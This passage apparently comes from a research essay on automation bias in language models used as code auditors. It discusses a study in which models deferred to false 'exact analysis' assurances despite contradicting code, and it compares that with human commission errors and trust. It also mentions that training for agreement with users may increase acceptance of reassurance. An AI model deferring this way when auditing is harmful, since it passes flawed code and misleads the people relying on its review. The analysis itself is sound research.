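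In the ordinary version of the task, the instructions stated that the analysis was "exact for this function's code". A model that accepts a false assurance is then partly doing as it was asked, like an operator whose manual describes the system as reliable. None of the alternatives in the comparison changed only that sentence. One introduced the tool as "sometimes wrong", but it still described the analysis as exact and also had the model reach a verdict before seeing the notes. It reduced the effect of false assurances only slightly. We therefore do not know how much of the models' deference came from the tool's description and how much they would show towards any tool.

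### How far the human terms fit

The term "commission error" is easy to apply to a language model because it describes behaviour. The model received wrong advice, and its verdict followed that advice even though the code contradicted it. Jovchevski and colleagues would require contrary evidence that the user could have consulted, which here was in the same set of instructions. The separate checking step also suggests the weak form of automation bias, a failure to check, rather than the strong form.

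However, "not checking" means something different for a language model. A student at a flight simulator who doesn't look at a gauge gets no information from it, but a language model processes the whole function along with the notes, so the contradicting line is always part of its input. Its written reasoning leaves out any explicit comparison, and Liu and Gao acknowledge that such reasoning does not always reflect what determined the answer. The cases where printed lines made no difference resemble those of the medical students who opened the right page of the drug reference and still prescribed the dangerous medicine.

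"Trust" fits the models less well. In Lee and See's sense, trust is an attitude and requires some vulnerability, but the study did not measure attitudes, and the models had nothing at stake. It is safer to say that they relied more on assurances than on alarms. The other main explanation of automation bias in people, that they are saving effort, applies only loosely to models. Models do not tire, but Liu and Gao suggest that an assurance may lead a model to use its reasoning on other parts of the function. They also suggest that training models to agree with their users may make the models more likely to accept a reassuring statement.

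The largest difference between the models and people is that the models' trust could not build up or collapse with experience, because each audit in the study started with no memory of the one before. Doctors who see too many useless alerts begin to dismiss them all, but the models kept comparing alarms with the code however many had been false. Nor could any number of false assurances make them suspicious of the next one.
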